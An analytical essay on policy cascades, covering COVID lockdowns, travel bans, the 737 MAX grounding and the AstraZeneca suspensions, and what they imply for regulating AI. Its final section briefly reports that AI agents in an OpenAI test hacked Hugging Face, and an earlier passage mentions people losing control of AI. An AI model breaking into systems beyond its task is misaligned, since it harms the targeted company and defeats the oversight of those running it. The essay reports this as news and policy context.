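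People may also change their behaviour because of a lockdown elsewhere. *Staggered Health Policy Adoption* reports that when an American county ordered people to stay at home, movement in neighbouring counties fell a third to a half as much as it did in the county itself. The effect was concentrated in neighbouring counties that shared a media market with the county, which suggests that people treated another government's order as a warning.

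This complicates comparisons between places with and without orders. Iowa never issued a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Illinois issued one in March. A study described by Indiana CTSI compared eight Iowa counties along the border with seven in Illinois. Case trends in the two groups were similar before the Illinois order, but afterwards estimated case rates were higher in the Iowa counties. If the order also kept some people in Iowa at home, the comparison understates the order's effect.

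### Whether the lockdowns were a mistake

In an interview in spiked's *How the West followed China into lockdown* (2020), Wennberg said it was problematic for elected governments to outsource decisions by copying everyone else. His objection is to how governments decided, so it would hold even if the lockdowns had saved millions of lives.

Sebhatu and colleagues say they cannot judge the best time for any country to act, and that following others may have led countries to lock down too early or too late. Suppose cases double every three days, and two countries would each do best to lock down at the same stage of their outbreaks. The first is ten days past that stage and the second is ten days short of it. If both lock down on the same day because a third country has, the first does so with about ten times as many cases as it would have had at the best time, while the second spends ten unnecessary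 days in lockdown. Locking down too late is probably a much worse mistake than locking down too early.

Governments overreacted if they did more than their combined evidence justified. In mid-March, that evidence included overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy and rapid growth in infections in several other countries. Western European governments probably wouldn't have done much less if they had pooled it, at least for the first few weeks. It is less clear whether countries that closed their schools before finding any infections overreacted, though some of them may not have been testing enough to find them.

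Researchers still disagree about how much the measures achieved. Flaxman and colleagues estimated the effects of five kinds of intervention from death counts, and Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) responded in *Nature* with *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. For the United States, *The Politics of Pandemics* concludes that stay-at-home orders increased social distancing, which slowed the growth in cases. Lin and Meissner (2020), in *Health vs. Wealth*, found only a weak link between the orders and slower case growth, and thought shocks common to all states mattered much more for how people behaved.

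Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, studied the first wave in 40 countries and found that the measures worked better in some, such as Switzerland and New Zealand, than in others, such as France and South Africa. A government that copied Switzerland's policy therefore could not count on getting the same results.

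These disputes are harder to settle because most countries closed schools, banned events and restricted movement in the same fortnight. Researchers struggle to tell which measure slowed the virus, or whether people would have stayed at home anyway. Governments would have learned more if they had deliberately varied their measures, but some would have had to accept a response they thought was worse.

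## The spread of travel bans, from January 2020 to Omicron

Governments restricted international travel before they closed schools, and unlike the school closures, these restrictions went against the WHO's advice. Under the International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005, states had also agreed to justify on public health grounds any travel measures that went beyond the WHO's recommendations.

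### Nine weeks in 2020

*The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) records when each state first restricted travel across its borders. It counts entry bans, flight suspensions, border closures and quarantines, but not travel warnings or temperature checks, which were compatible with the WHO's advice. The first state acted on 20 January. Worsnop's later paper, *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre*, analyses all 196 parties to the regulations.

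| Date in 2020 | What the WHO said | States with a border restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January | Advised against any travel or trade restrictions | None |
| 30 January | Declared an emergency and again recommended no travel or trade restrictions | 55 before the declaration |
| 11 February | Repeated the advice, but accepted that short restrictions might gain time early in an outbreak | Almost half by 7 February |
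| 29 February | Still advised against restrictions, but said some could help temporarily in places with few international connections | 125 |
| 11 March | Called COVID-19 a pandemic | All by 24 March |

The 55 early states include the members of Europe's Schengen area, which jointly stopped issuing visas in China on 29 January. Counting these states separately would treat one joint decision as more than twenty. Worsnop and colleagues exclude the Schengen members and find that only 27 other states had acted before the declaration.

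Grépin and four colleagues (2024) counted every kind of travel measure, including screening, and found that over 60% of WHO member states had at least one before the declaration. Taiwan acted first in their data, adopting a measure for travellers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day China notified the WHO of the outbreak.

Around the time of the declaration, about 40% of member states had travel measures aimed specifically at China, and by the pandemic announcement more than 80% did. Almost none singled out Italy, Iran or South Korea until the last week of February, but within three weeks about 60% did. In the third week of March alone, 177 of the 194 member states adopted some travel measure. Only six member states had closed their borders completely before the pandemic announcement, but nearly 35% did so within the following month.

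Low-income countries were the most likely to close their borders completely. Almost 70% did so soon after the pandemic announcement, whereas only about 40% of high-income countries ever did. One possible reason is that a poor country can close an airport more easily than it can test everyone who lands there.

Travel bans had not spread this widely in earlier outbreaks. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that nearly a quarter of states had defied the WHO's advice on travel and trade during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

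### Why the WHO's advice had so little effect

Many governments acted on the emergency declaration in the WHO's statement of 30 January rather than on the advice that came with it. Worsnop and colleagues estimate that over the next three days states imposed their first restrictions at nearly ten times the usual daily rate, after allowing for changes in reported cases and news coverage. They put the rate at about five times the usual in the three days after the pandemic announcement. Japan, the United States, and Antigua and Barbuda all cited the emergency declaration when they announced restrictions on travellers from China.

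Worsnop and colleagues argue that the declaration's exact date was partly chance, since the WHO's emergency committee had met a week earlier and split over whether to recommend one. They also found that more states acted in the few days after each announcement than in the few days before. But the United States announced its ban on 31 January, within the same few days, so some of the states that acted that weekend may have been following the United States instead of the WHO.

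Governments may have given the WHO's travel advice little weight because it hardly ever changed. Between 2005 and 2020, the WHO recommended only one border measure other than exit screening, for polio in 2014. In the cascade model, a government learns nothing from a signal that would be the same whether or not the danger was real. Governments could learn more from the WHO's emergency declaration, because the WHO doesn't declare an emergency over every outbreak.

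Governments also faced almost no penalty for ignoring the advice. They were supposed to send the WHO a justification within 48 hours of imposing a serious restriction, but by 7 February two-thirds of countries had not reported their measures. The WHO can publicly name governments that break this rule, but it has avoided doing so, probably in part because it depends on them for money.

Most voters never heard that the WHO had recommended against travel bans. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025), in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, note that news reports in many countries rarely mentioned it. They ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain in which people read about a government planning a ban during a future flu pandemic. Support for the ban fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation when an opposition party criticised it, and by another quarter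 when the party cited the WHO. But criticising a ban often damaged the opposition's standing, so politicians had good reason not to criticise bans.

### Copying or shared instincts

Worsnop found that in January and February 2020, states were somewhat slower to restrict travel when more of their regional neighbours already had. If governments were copying their neighbours' bans, they should have acted sooner in that situation. The estimated hazard rate was 0.95, where a figure above 1 would have meant that neighbours' bans sped a state up.

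Her model counts days from 1 January for every state, so a shock that alarmed all of them on the same date can't be mistaken for copying, as it could be in Sebhatu and colleagues' study of lockdowns. The result still doesn't rule out copying. States that hold out after their neighbours have acted are probably more reluctant, which would lower the estimate. The test also can't detect copying of a distant power such as the United States.

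Domestic politics was a better predictor. Worsnop compared governments at the upper and lower quartiles of an index of how far they justify their rule in nationalist terms. The more nationalist government was 18.5 percentage points more likely to restrict travel by the end of February and, on any given day, 2.3 times as likely to do so. After its first border restriction, it was about 40% less likely on any given day to issue a stay-at-home order. Worsnop calls this security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. Risk mattered too, since states close to Wuhan were 2.8 times as likely to act on a given day as distant ones.

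Kenwick and Simmons, in *Pandemic Response as Border Politics*, emphasise countries' pre-pandemic commitment to controlling their borders. They score this commitment using each country's border walls, inspection posts and share of police stations near the frontier. Countries with higher scores had stricter travel controls in the first half of 2020 (a correlation of 0.40), while the link with domestic restrictions was weaker (0.18). The stronger correlation accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Worsnop found no clear link between these scores and states' first restrictions.

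Voters in many countries wanted closed borders, which gave governments a reason to close them even without another country's example. Kenwick and Simmons cite a poll of 12,000 people in twelve countries in mid-March 2020, in which 62% of Americans agreed that their country should let nobody in or out until the virus was contained. Support reached about 80% in some places.

The evidence of regional copying is weaker for the first travel bans than for lockdowns. Most of the pattern could be explained by a common shock to governments inclined to respond in similar ways, although smaller states may well have followed the United States.

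### The rush to ban flights over Omicron

South Africa reported a new variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021. By the time the WHO classed it as a variant of concern and named it Omicron two days later, the first travel bans were in force.

| Government | Announced | Restriction | Lifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 25 November | Suspended flights from six southern African countries | 15 December |
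| European Union members | 26 November | Agreed to restrict travel from seven southern African countries | 10 January 2022 |
| Canada | 26 November | Barred foreigners who had recently been in seven southern African countries | 18 December |
| United States | 26 November | Barred most non-citizens who had recently been in eight southern African countries, from 29 November | 31 December |

By 30 November Israel and Japan had gone further and closed their borders to almost all foreign visitors.

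*Omicron*, a paper on the lessons of the South African discovery, describes Britain's ban as the start of a sequence that led to the other bans. The dates fit that account, but they also fit a common shock, because all the governments in the table decided within about two days of the same South African report. Britain had one of the world's largest programmes for sequencing the virus, so other governments might have taken its ban as a sign that its scientists were worried. Reputational herding is also possible. British ministers had been criticised that spring for acting too slowly against the Delta variant from India, and few governments would have wanted to explain why they were still accepting flights that others had stopped.

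Omicron had already left southern Africa. *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations* dates the earliest South African samples to 8 November. *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* examines early infections in Belgium, Switzerland and Germany. The investigators first suspected that a South African team had brought the virus to the tournament, but genetic analysis didn't support this. It suggested that the infections shared an ancestor from around 3 or 4 November, and they concluded that Omicron had been spreading in Europe earlier than they had thought.

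Omicron had reached Europe by 14 November, eleven days before Britain announced its ban. If infections doubled every three days, one infection on 14 November would have grown to about 13 by the day of the announcement. *SARS‐CoV‐2 Omicron variant* reports that the variant had probably spread in western Europe before scientists detected it in southern Africa. The first bans nevertheless covered only southern Africa. When Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, Omicron was already the dominant strain there.

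### What the bans achieved

As with lockdowns, whether a ban worked is a separate question from why a government adopted it.

*The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus outbreak* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) modelled the first weeks of the pandemic. It estimated that closing Wuhan delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by almost 80% until mid-February. In the model, even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China made only a modest difference unless transmission within communities also fell by at least half.

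Such a large cut in imported cases gains little time because infections grow exponentially. If a country imports one-fifth as many cases, its outbreak is delayed by the time cases take to grow fivefold, which is seven days if they double every three days. Kenwick and Simmons report that very strict border controls gain a week or so at best. A government can use that week to prepare hospitals and domestic restrictions, but the nationalist governments that were quickest to restrict travel tended to be slower with domestic measures.

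A ban also helps some countries more than others. *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19* (Russell and colleagues, 2021) estimated what share of new infections would have been imported if people had travelled as much as in 2019. The share would have been above 10% in 102 of 136 countries in May 2020 and in 56 of 162 countries in September. A country with few infections could therefore have had a good reason to ban travel, while a neighbour with a large outbreak gained almost nothing by copying it.

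Canada's later bans on travel from places with new variants may have had larger benefits. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* estimates that they prevented 995 introductions of the virus, about 971,000 diagnosed cases and 561 deaths. The suspension of flights from India accounted for over 700,000 of those cases. The lower estimates for all the bans are about 321,000 cases and 185 deaths. The higher estimates imply nearly a thousand diagnosed cases per introduction, and the benefit would be smaller if more of the blocked introductions would have died out on their own.

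Iraq imposed its targeted travel ban much too late to keep Delta out. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* finds that the variant had arrived three months before the ban and had already been spreading locally for about two months.

Later reviews were more favourable to travel measures than the WHO was in January 2020. According to Grépin and colleagues, these reviews suggest that quarantine combined with testing can be worthwhile if a country applies it early and to all arrivals. But of all the travel measures, quarantine was the one governments were least likely to apply to every country. Many of the bans may therefore have been poorly designed, which is a different mistake from overreacting to weak evidence.

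Overreaction is easier to identify in the 2009 swine flu outbreak. According to Good Authority, over 40 countries banned pork from places with swine flu, although the WHO and the World Trade Organization had stressed that pork could not spread the disease.

### Travellers who go elsewhere

A ban can push risk towards countries that don't have one. Suppose 1,000 people a week leave a country with an outbreak, split equally among ten destinations, and 1% of them are infected. Some destinations then ban these travellers. Half of those affected stay at home, and the other half go in equal numbers to the countries that are still open.

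| Countries with a ban | Arrivals per week in each open country | Infected arrivals per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 217 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 550 | 5.5 |

A government willing to accept two infected arrivals a week will stay open until seven others have closed, and then close too. It is responding to a real increase in its own risk and has learned nothing from the others about how dangerous the virus is, though an observer who saw only the dates might call this a cascade. The bans reduce the total number of infected arrivals from 10 a week to 5.5 when nine countries have closed, but the last open country receives all 5.5.

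The virus can also reach countries that banned travel only from the original source, if it first spreads in a country that stayed open and travellers then carry it onward. *Regional importation and asymmetric within-country spread of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern in the Netherlands* finds that the four variants of concern detected there up to August 2021 came mainly from European neighbours, including while the Netherlands restricted flights from the countries where the variants had first emerged. Most early introductions in the Iraqi study also came from nearby countries.

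This gives a government a reason to extend its ban from the source to other countries the virus has reached, as many did in March 2020. But neither study shows that the bans themselves caused travellers to change their routes, so the evidence for diversion is much weaker than the evidence for indirect spread.

Each travel ban gives the remaining countries a reason to adopt one, because infected travellers may go there instead. A restriction on AI could instead make others less likely, because many governments would welcome companies that left a stricter country.

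### The penalty for reporting first

South Africa's government complained that the Omicron bans punished it for being good at detecting variants. More than 40 countries had similarly barred travellers from Britain in December 2020 after it announced the Alpha variant. A country that expects such bans may delay reporting a discovery.

Suppose a government has found a worrying variant and thinks another country may have found it too. It will lose 10 in trade and travel if it reports first, but only 2 if the other country does. Waiting a week adds a loss of 3 because its own response starts later, and after that week it will report in any case. Waiting is better if the chance that the other country will report during the week is above 37.5%. If both governments reason this way, each may wait for the other while the variant spreads. If the loss from reporting first were below 5, neither would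 gain by waiting.

Kobayashi (2023), in *No Entry in a Pandemic*, lists concealment among the harms of border closures, because countries that expect others to shut them out have a reason to hide or play down outbreaks. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, argues that the WHO can make states, especially politically isolated ones, more willing to report outbreaks by using its power to release information about them itself. Strict bans may also encourage travellers to cross borders unofficially or lie about their symptoms and where they have been, according to Good Authority.

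It is hard to know how often governments hide outbreaks to avoid travel bans, since successful concealment leaves no public record. The risk of a ban doesn't always deter governments from reporting. South Africa reported Omicron promptly, although several countries had banned its travellers after it reported the Beta variant a year earlier.

A country whose institute first reported a dangerous AI system could face a similar penalty if others responded by barring all of that country's models. Later reports would then be slower, so other governments would have less evidence of their own when they had to decide, and more reason to rely on what their neighbours were doing.

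## How a shared response is reversed or becomes locked in

Governments lifted the main Omicron travel bans within seven weeks. Other emergency measures last much longer. In 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, governments limited carry-on liquids to about 100 ml per container. Many airports still enforce that limit twenty years later. How long a shared response lasts depends partly on how much evidence supports it and partly on what has since come to rely on it.

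### Why a cascade is easy to overturn

In the simple model with p = 0.7, a cascade of restrictions is based on two signals, which together give an 84.5% probability of danger. That probability stays the same however many governments join. Suppose researchers then publish findings that point to safety, each as reliable as one government's private signal.

| Public findings pointing to safety | Probability of danger on public evidence | What the next government does |
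| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84.5% | Restricts, whatever its own signal |
| 1 | 70% | Follows its own signal |
| 2 | 50% | Follows its own signal |
| 3 | 30% | Follows its own signal |
| 4 | 15.5% | Does not restrict, whatever its own signal |

Two findings cancel the first two governments' signals and restore even odds, so the next government is in the same position as the first. A single stronger finding, one that is right 95% of the time, would lower the probability of danger from 84.5% to 22%. Even a government with an alarming signal of its own would then estimate the probability of danger at 40% and would not restrict.

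Governments that have already joined can reconsider too. After two reassuring findings, a follower whose own signal pointed to safety puts the probability of danger at 30% and has reason to repeal its restrictions, while one with an alarming signal puts it at 70% and keeps them. If 19 followers reconsider at the same time, about 13 will repeal if AI is safe and about six if it is dangerous. Their decisions reveal the signals that the cascade had hidden, and would usually leave little doubt about whether AI is dangerous.

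Bikhchandani and colleagues call this property fragility. They suggest the rise and fall of surgical fashions as a possible example, since doctors often rely on what other doctors do. Pressure to conform, by contrast, would make a practice more stable. They also describe models in which the truth can change and behaviour may switch much more often than the truth does. The danger from AI could change with each generation of models, so governments might swing between alarm and neglect more often than the danger warrants.

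But a government that counts ten copied restrictions as ten independent signals would need ten contrary findings to get back to even odds.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, and regulators elsewhere had long relied on its judgment about which planes were safe.

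| Date in March 2019 | Decisions on the 737 MAX |
| --- | --- |
| 11 March | China grounds its fleet, and Indonesia follows about nine hours later. The FAA tells other countries that the aircraft is still airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, France and Germany act, and the EU's aviation agency suspends flights across the bloc. The FAA says it has no basis for a grounding |
| 13 March | New Zealand, Hong Kong, Canada and the United States act |

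China said it had its own reasons. Li Jian, deputy head of its aviation regulator, complained that the FAA and Boeing had not given satisfactory answers about the aircraft's software after the first crash. "They have had difficulty making a decision, so we took the lead," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety* (2019). Both the newspaper and Reuters, in *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX*, called what followed a cascade.

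Every regulator had seen the same two crashes, so the dates of the groundings don't establish that regulators followed one another. Suppose that, over as many flights as the MAX had made by then, a sound aircraft would have 0.1 fatal crashes on average and a seriously flawed one would have two. The chance of at least two crashes is then about 0.5% for the sound aircraft and 59% for the flawed one. A regulator that had put the chance of a serious flaw at 1% should have raised it to about 56%. The inputs are illustrative, but the result suggests a careful regulator could have grounded the MAX without a foreign example. The EU agency's stated reasons fit this explanation. It cited the similarities between the crashes and how unusual it was for such a new aircraft to have two fatal accidents in under six months.

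Other governments' decisions probably still mattered. Palazzo and Whitley (2019), in *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World*, reported that the later bans were helping to legitimise China's verdict, and that New Zealand acted after talking to other regulators. Groundings also spread for reasons unrelated to safety. Sunwing, a Canadian airline, stopped flying its four MAX jets before Canada required it to, citing commercial reasons that included airspace closures at some of its destinations. Each new ban made the aircraft less useful, so there was less to lose from the next one.

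The FAA held out for two days before grounding the plane. On 12 March its acting head said that no other regulator had supplied data that would justify a grounding. He had a point, since a foreign ban is weak evidence if the regulator that imposed it has no more information than everyone else. But the FAA had alarming evidence of its own. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an FAA analysis made after the Lion Air crash. The analysis predicted another 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing fixed the flight-control software. The staff never learned which senior officials had known about the analysis.

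The FAA had let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and had relied on pilots to cope with any failure. A foreign regulator that took this to mean that test results were reassuring would have been badly misled.

Better evidence arrived on 13 March. Boeing showed the FAA that the flight paths of the two aircraft matched. Investigators had also recovered a part showing that the Ethiopian jet's wing flaps were retracted, which is when the suspect software operates. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. Canada's transport minister, who had earlier said he wouldn't hesitate to fly on a MAX, also cited new data when he banned the plane that day, according to Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*. By then the United States was almost alone in still allowing the MAX to fly, so political pressure may have contributed to the reversal, but both governments also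 had new evidence.

Investigators later confirmed that the software, called MCAS, had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The Ethiopian investigators' final report, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, named this as the most probable cause. American investigators thought this account incomplete and, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. Even if they were right, two crews had failed to make that recovery. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's design assumptions and secrecy, and grossly insufficient FAA oversight. The regulators who grounded the aircraft on 11 and 12 March were right to do so, although they knew little of this at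 the time.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Other regulators did not immediately follow, and Reuters reported that they were checking the FAA's work first. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. The long grounding had also given engineers time to find other faults, including wires too close together in about a dozen places and flight computers that failed to start properly after a software update. Regulators had first grounded the plane after two crashes with little explanation, but they now had much better evidence, so no single reassuring announcement was likely to settle their concerns.

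### The AstraZeneca suspensions

Two years later, European governments suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots in people who had received it.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 March | Denmark suspends the vaccine, and Norway and Iceland follow the same day |
| 14 March | Ireland and the Netherlands suspend it |
| 15 March | Germany suspends it, followed within hours by France, Italy and Spain |
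| 18 March | The European Medicines Agency (EMA) says that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| 19 March | Germany, France and Italy resume |
| 24 March | Spain resumes |
| 14 April | Denmark drops the vaccine permanently |
| 12 May | Norway drops it too |

Germany had its own evidence. Its vaccine regulator knew of seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among about 1.6 million vaccinated people, when about one would be expected. The probability of seven or more cases occurring by chance was below 1 in 10,000. Italy's decision looks much more like copying. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, told a newspaper the next day that the country had suspended the vaccine because several other European countries, including Germany and France, had done so. He called the choice political, which could mean reputational herding.

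The EMA had access to reports from across Europe. It found no overall increase in blood clots, but it couldn't rule out a link with a rare kind of clot that occurs with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. It had reviewed 25 possible cases among about 20 million vaccinated people.

Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccinations the next day. The cascade model predicts this kind of rapid collapse when a credible public finding appears, but the resumptions don't prove there was a cascade. Governments had presented the suspensions as temporary while the EMA investigated, so a government that had relied entirely on its own evidence might also have resumed that day.

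Denmark and Norway, which had moved first, never resumed using the vaccine. This also fits the model, because early movers rely on their own signals and have less reason to reverse their decisions than those who copied them. Norwegian doctors had seen five severe cases among about 130,000 vaccinated people. But both countries had fairly few infections and could use other vaccines, so they lost less by giving up this one than France or Italy would have.

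Later evidence supported the early movers' concern about clots. In April the EMA listed the unusual clots as a very rare side effect. Researchers who followed about 281,000 vaccinated Danes and Norwegians found 2.5 more clots in the brain's veins per 100,000 people than expected. Whether the risk justified stopping vaccination depended heavily on age. Statisticians at Cambridge's Winton Centre estimated that, at low infection rates, the vaccine would prevent about 14 intensive care admissions over 16 weeks and cause 0.2 serious clots for every 100,000 people in their sixties. For people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 clots.

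So the suspensions were partly right. Governments had reason to stop vaccinating young adults, at least where infections were low and other vaccines were available, but much less reason to stop vaccinating older people. Several later set age limits for the vaccine. France resumed only for people aged 55 and over, and Germany limited it mainly to those over 60 at the end of March.

A four-day pause delays each dose by only four days, unless people then refuse it. The pause could therefore do more harm by reducing confidence than by delaying doses. In YouGov polls, the share of people who thought the vaccine safe fell between February and March from 59% to 38% in Spain and from 54% to 36% in Italy. The polls don't show how much of the fall was due to the suspensions and how much to the clots, which would have made headlines anyway. A government that had kept vaccinating and said nothing might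 also have lost trust when the side effect became public.

A herd can also be plainly wrong, as with the pork bans of 2009. The speed of a shared response is weak evidence of whether it is correct. Regulators took two days to ground the MAX across much of the world, and their decision has proved better justified than most of the travel bans.

### What keeps a response in place

Suppose that changing policy in either direction causes a loss R, in legislative time, disruption and embarrassment, on top of C (the loss from acting on a false danger) or L (the loss from ignoring a real one). If C and L are equal and R is half as large, a government introduces restrictions only when it thinks the danger is more than 75% likely to be real, and lifts existing ones only when that probability falls below 25%. Two countries with identical evidence could therefore keep opposite policies for years because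 of what each happened to do first. If R is as large as C or larger, the government never lifts its restrictions, even once it is certain that the danger was imaginary.

Laws without end dates raise R, because ending them takes a new decision that somebody has to be responsible for. American airports began asking passengers to take off their shoes after a man tried to detonate a bomb hidden in his shoes on a flight in December 2001. The government dropped the general requirement only in July 2025. An official who lifts such a rule gets little credit if nothing happens and most of the blame if something goes wrong. Legislators can also write inaction into law, for example by promising an industry that they won't regulate it for ten years.

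A new agency's jobs and budget depend on the danger continuing, and its experts may also be the people whom ministers ask whether the danger has passed. Those experts may be honest, and may be the first to notice that a rule is useless, but they have less reason than outsiders to look for evidence of it. Institutions can also support inaction. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused the FAA of having become too close to Boeing. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review of the MCAS software that found no breach of the rules, but compliance turned out to be a poor guide to safety.

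Money already spent shouldn't affect a decision, but past investment can change what a government would gain or lose by reversing a policy. Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, to close all its nuclear power stations by the end of 2022. When Russian gas supplies collapsed in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors open only until the following April. Operators had planned their staff and fuel around closure, so reversing the policy would have cost far more than never adopting it. If an AI laboratory moves abroad because of a restriction, it may not return when the restriction is lifted, so the government may gain less from repeal than it would have gained from never imposing the restriction.

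Investment can entrench inaction in the same way. Suppose C and L start equal, so a government would restrict AI at a probability of danger above 50%, ignoring the cost of changing policy. Companies then build data centres, banks and hospitals come to rely on the models, and C grows to three times L. The threshold rises to 75%. A government that now puts the probability of danger at 70% does not restrict AI, although it would have done so on the same evidence a few years earlier.

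Leaders who have publicly defended a policy have a further reason to keep it. The psychologist Barry Staw reported in 1976 that business students put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. In February 2019, less than a month before the Ethiopian crash, FAA officials described the Lion Air accident to two congressmen as a "one-off", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. That statement might have made it harder for them to treat a second crash as part of a pattern. But leaders don't always keep to such commitments. Canada's minister gave up his within a day or so, and new data gave him a respectable reason to.

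A policy can also prevent the evidence that might overturn it from appearing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that automated AI research is dangerous. If the research is dangerous, each year of unrestricted work has a 30% chance of producing a visible but survivable warning. After five years without a warning, the government should lower its estimate to about 20%. If it had halted the research instead, it would have learned nothing from five years without a warning, because none would have appeared whether or not the research was dangerous.

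Complete bans can prevent learning, which is an argument against them, but that argument depends on the events that serve as warnings being survivable. The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash, and most regulators changed their minds after a second crash killed 157 people. Inaction can also prevent learning. If governments don't require laboratories to record how much of their research AI has automated, they may later be unable to reconstruct how quickly the automation happened.

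### Which is harder to undo when AI moves fast

When progress is fast, a delay in correcting a mistake matters more. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 89 days, they would grow about eightfold while a government spent nine months passing a law, but only by about a quarter while it spent a month suspending an existing restriction. Time horizons don't measure danger and the trend may not last, but most governments can suspend a rule faster than they can write one, find staff to enforce it and get access to the companies' data.

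Fast progress should also make mistaken restrictions easier to notice. Model releases give evaluators new evidence every few months, and a country that has restricted AI can watch what happens in countries that haven't. Its companies will complain as foreign competitors pull ahead. A single country may find it harder to keep a justified restriction than to drop a needless one.

The effects of a restriction can outlast it. A country that loses its researchers for two years of fast progress may never catch up, and patients who needed a delayed treatment may have died. Coordinated restrictions could be harder to reverse than national ones. If every country with a large laboratory joined, there would be no comparable country without the restrictions to learn from, and each member might refuse to relax its rules until the others did. Any company that benefited from a restriction would also defend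 it out of self-interest.

If the danger is real, inaction is probably harder to reverse than restriction. People could lose control of AI, and a company can't recall a model once others have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. If the danger isn't real, a long restriction may well do more lasting damage than inaction.

A government that has declined to restrict AI can reverse that decision within weeks if it already has legal powers, trained staff and a supply of company data. Without these preparations, it could need a year or more before a decision to act had any effect.

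## How governments responded to the warnings of 2026

Between September and early December 2026, governments responded to the warnings about AI with speeches, joint declarations, voluntary agreements and stronger cyber defences. None of the responses described here capped or halted AI research. In early 2020, by contrast, 157 countries closed their schools in less than two months.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
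| --- | --- |
| Mid-September | President Trump says that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs |
| 21 September | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declare that AI must stay under human control |
| 22 September | At the UN, the French and Finnish presidents press for stronger controls, and Trump rejects any international scheme |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China |
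| 28 September | Heads of state issue "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 18 November | Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warns about the lack of global AI governance |
| 30 November | Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposes a "Manchester Compact", and AISI publishes its letter to him |
| 2 December | American agencies urge a faster move to new encryption |

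### From the UN meetings to mid-November

Governments had all seen the same alarming event over the summer, when AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The 22 countries adopted their declaration the same day. Two days later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

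The 22 governments decided together, as the Schengen countries did on visas in January 2020, so their signatures aren't 22 separate judgements. The principle was also easy to accept, whether a government expected a catastrophe or thought AI was already well under control.

Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and he described the week as a groundswell. But he thought the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination fell short. He wanted every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market.

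His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president's website published on 28 September. He said heads of state had recognised for the first time that companies could not manage the risks of AI alone. He wanted these leaders to go further and press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had made it safe. Finland had also led the declaration a week earlier, so the two statements are not independent evidence of alarm.

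Trump had already posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In that post, he addressed who should be in charge but not how dangerous AI was.

His administration then took two steps that a government sure of its safety would have had less reason to take. After a summit with Xi Jinping, it announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but by signing it Trump and the companies at least acknowledged a need for controls.

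Britain announced its international plans in the same week as the UN meetings. Koopman (2026) reported on 23 September, in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, that Burnham wanted governments, not technology companies, to take the biggest decisions about AI. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling two weeks later to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

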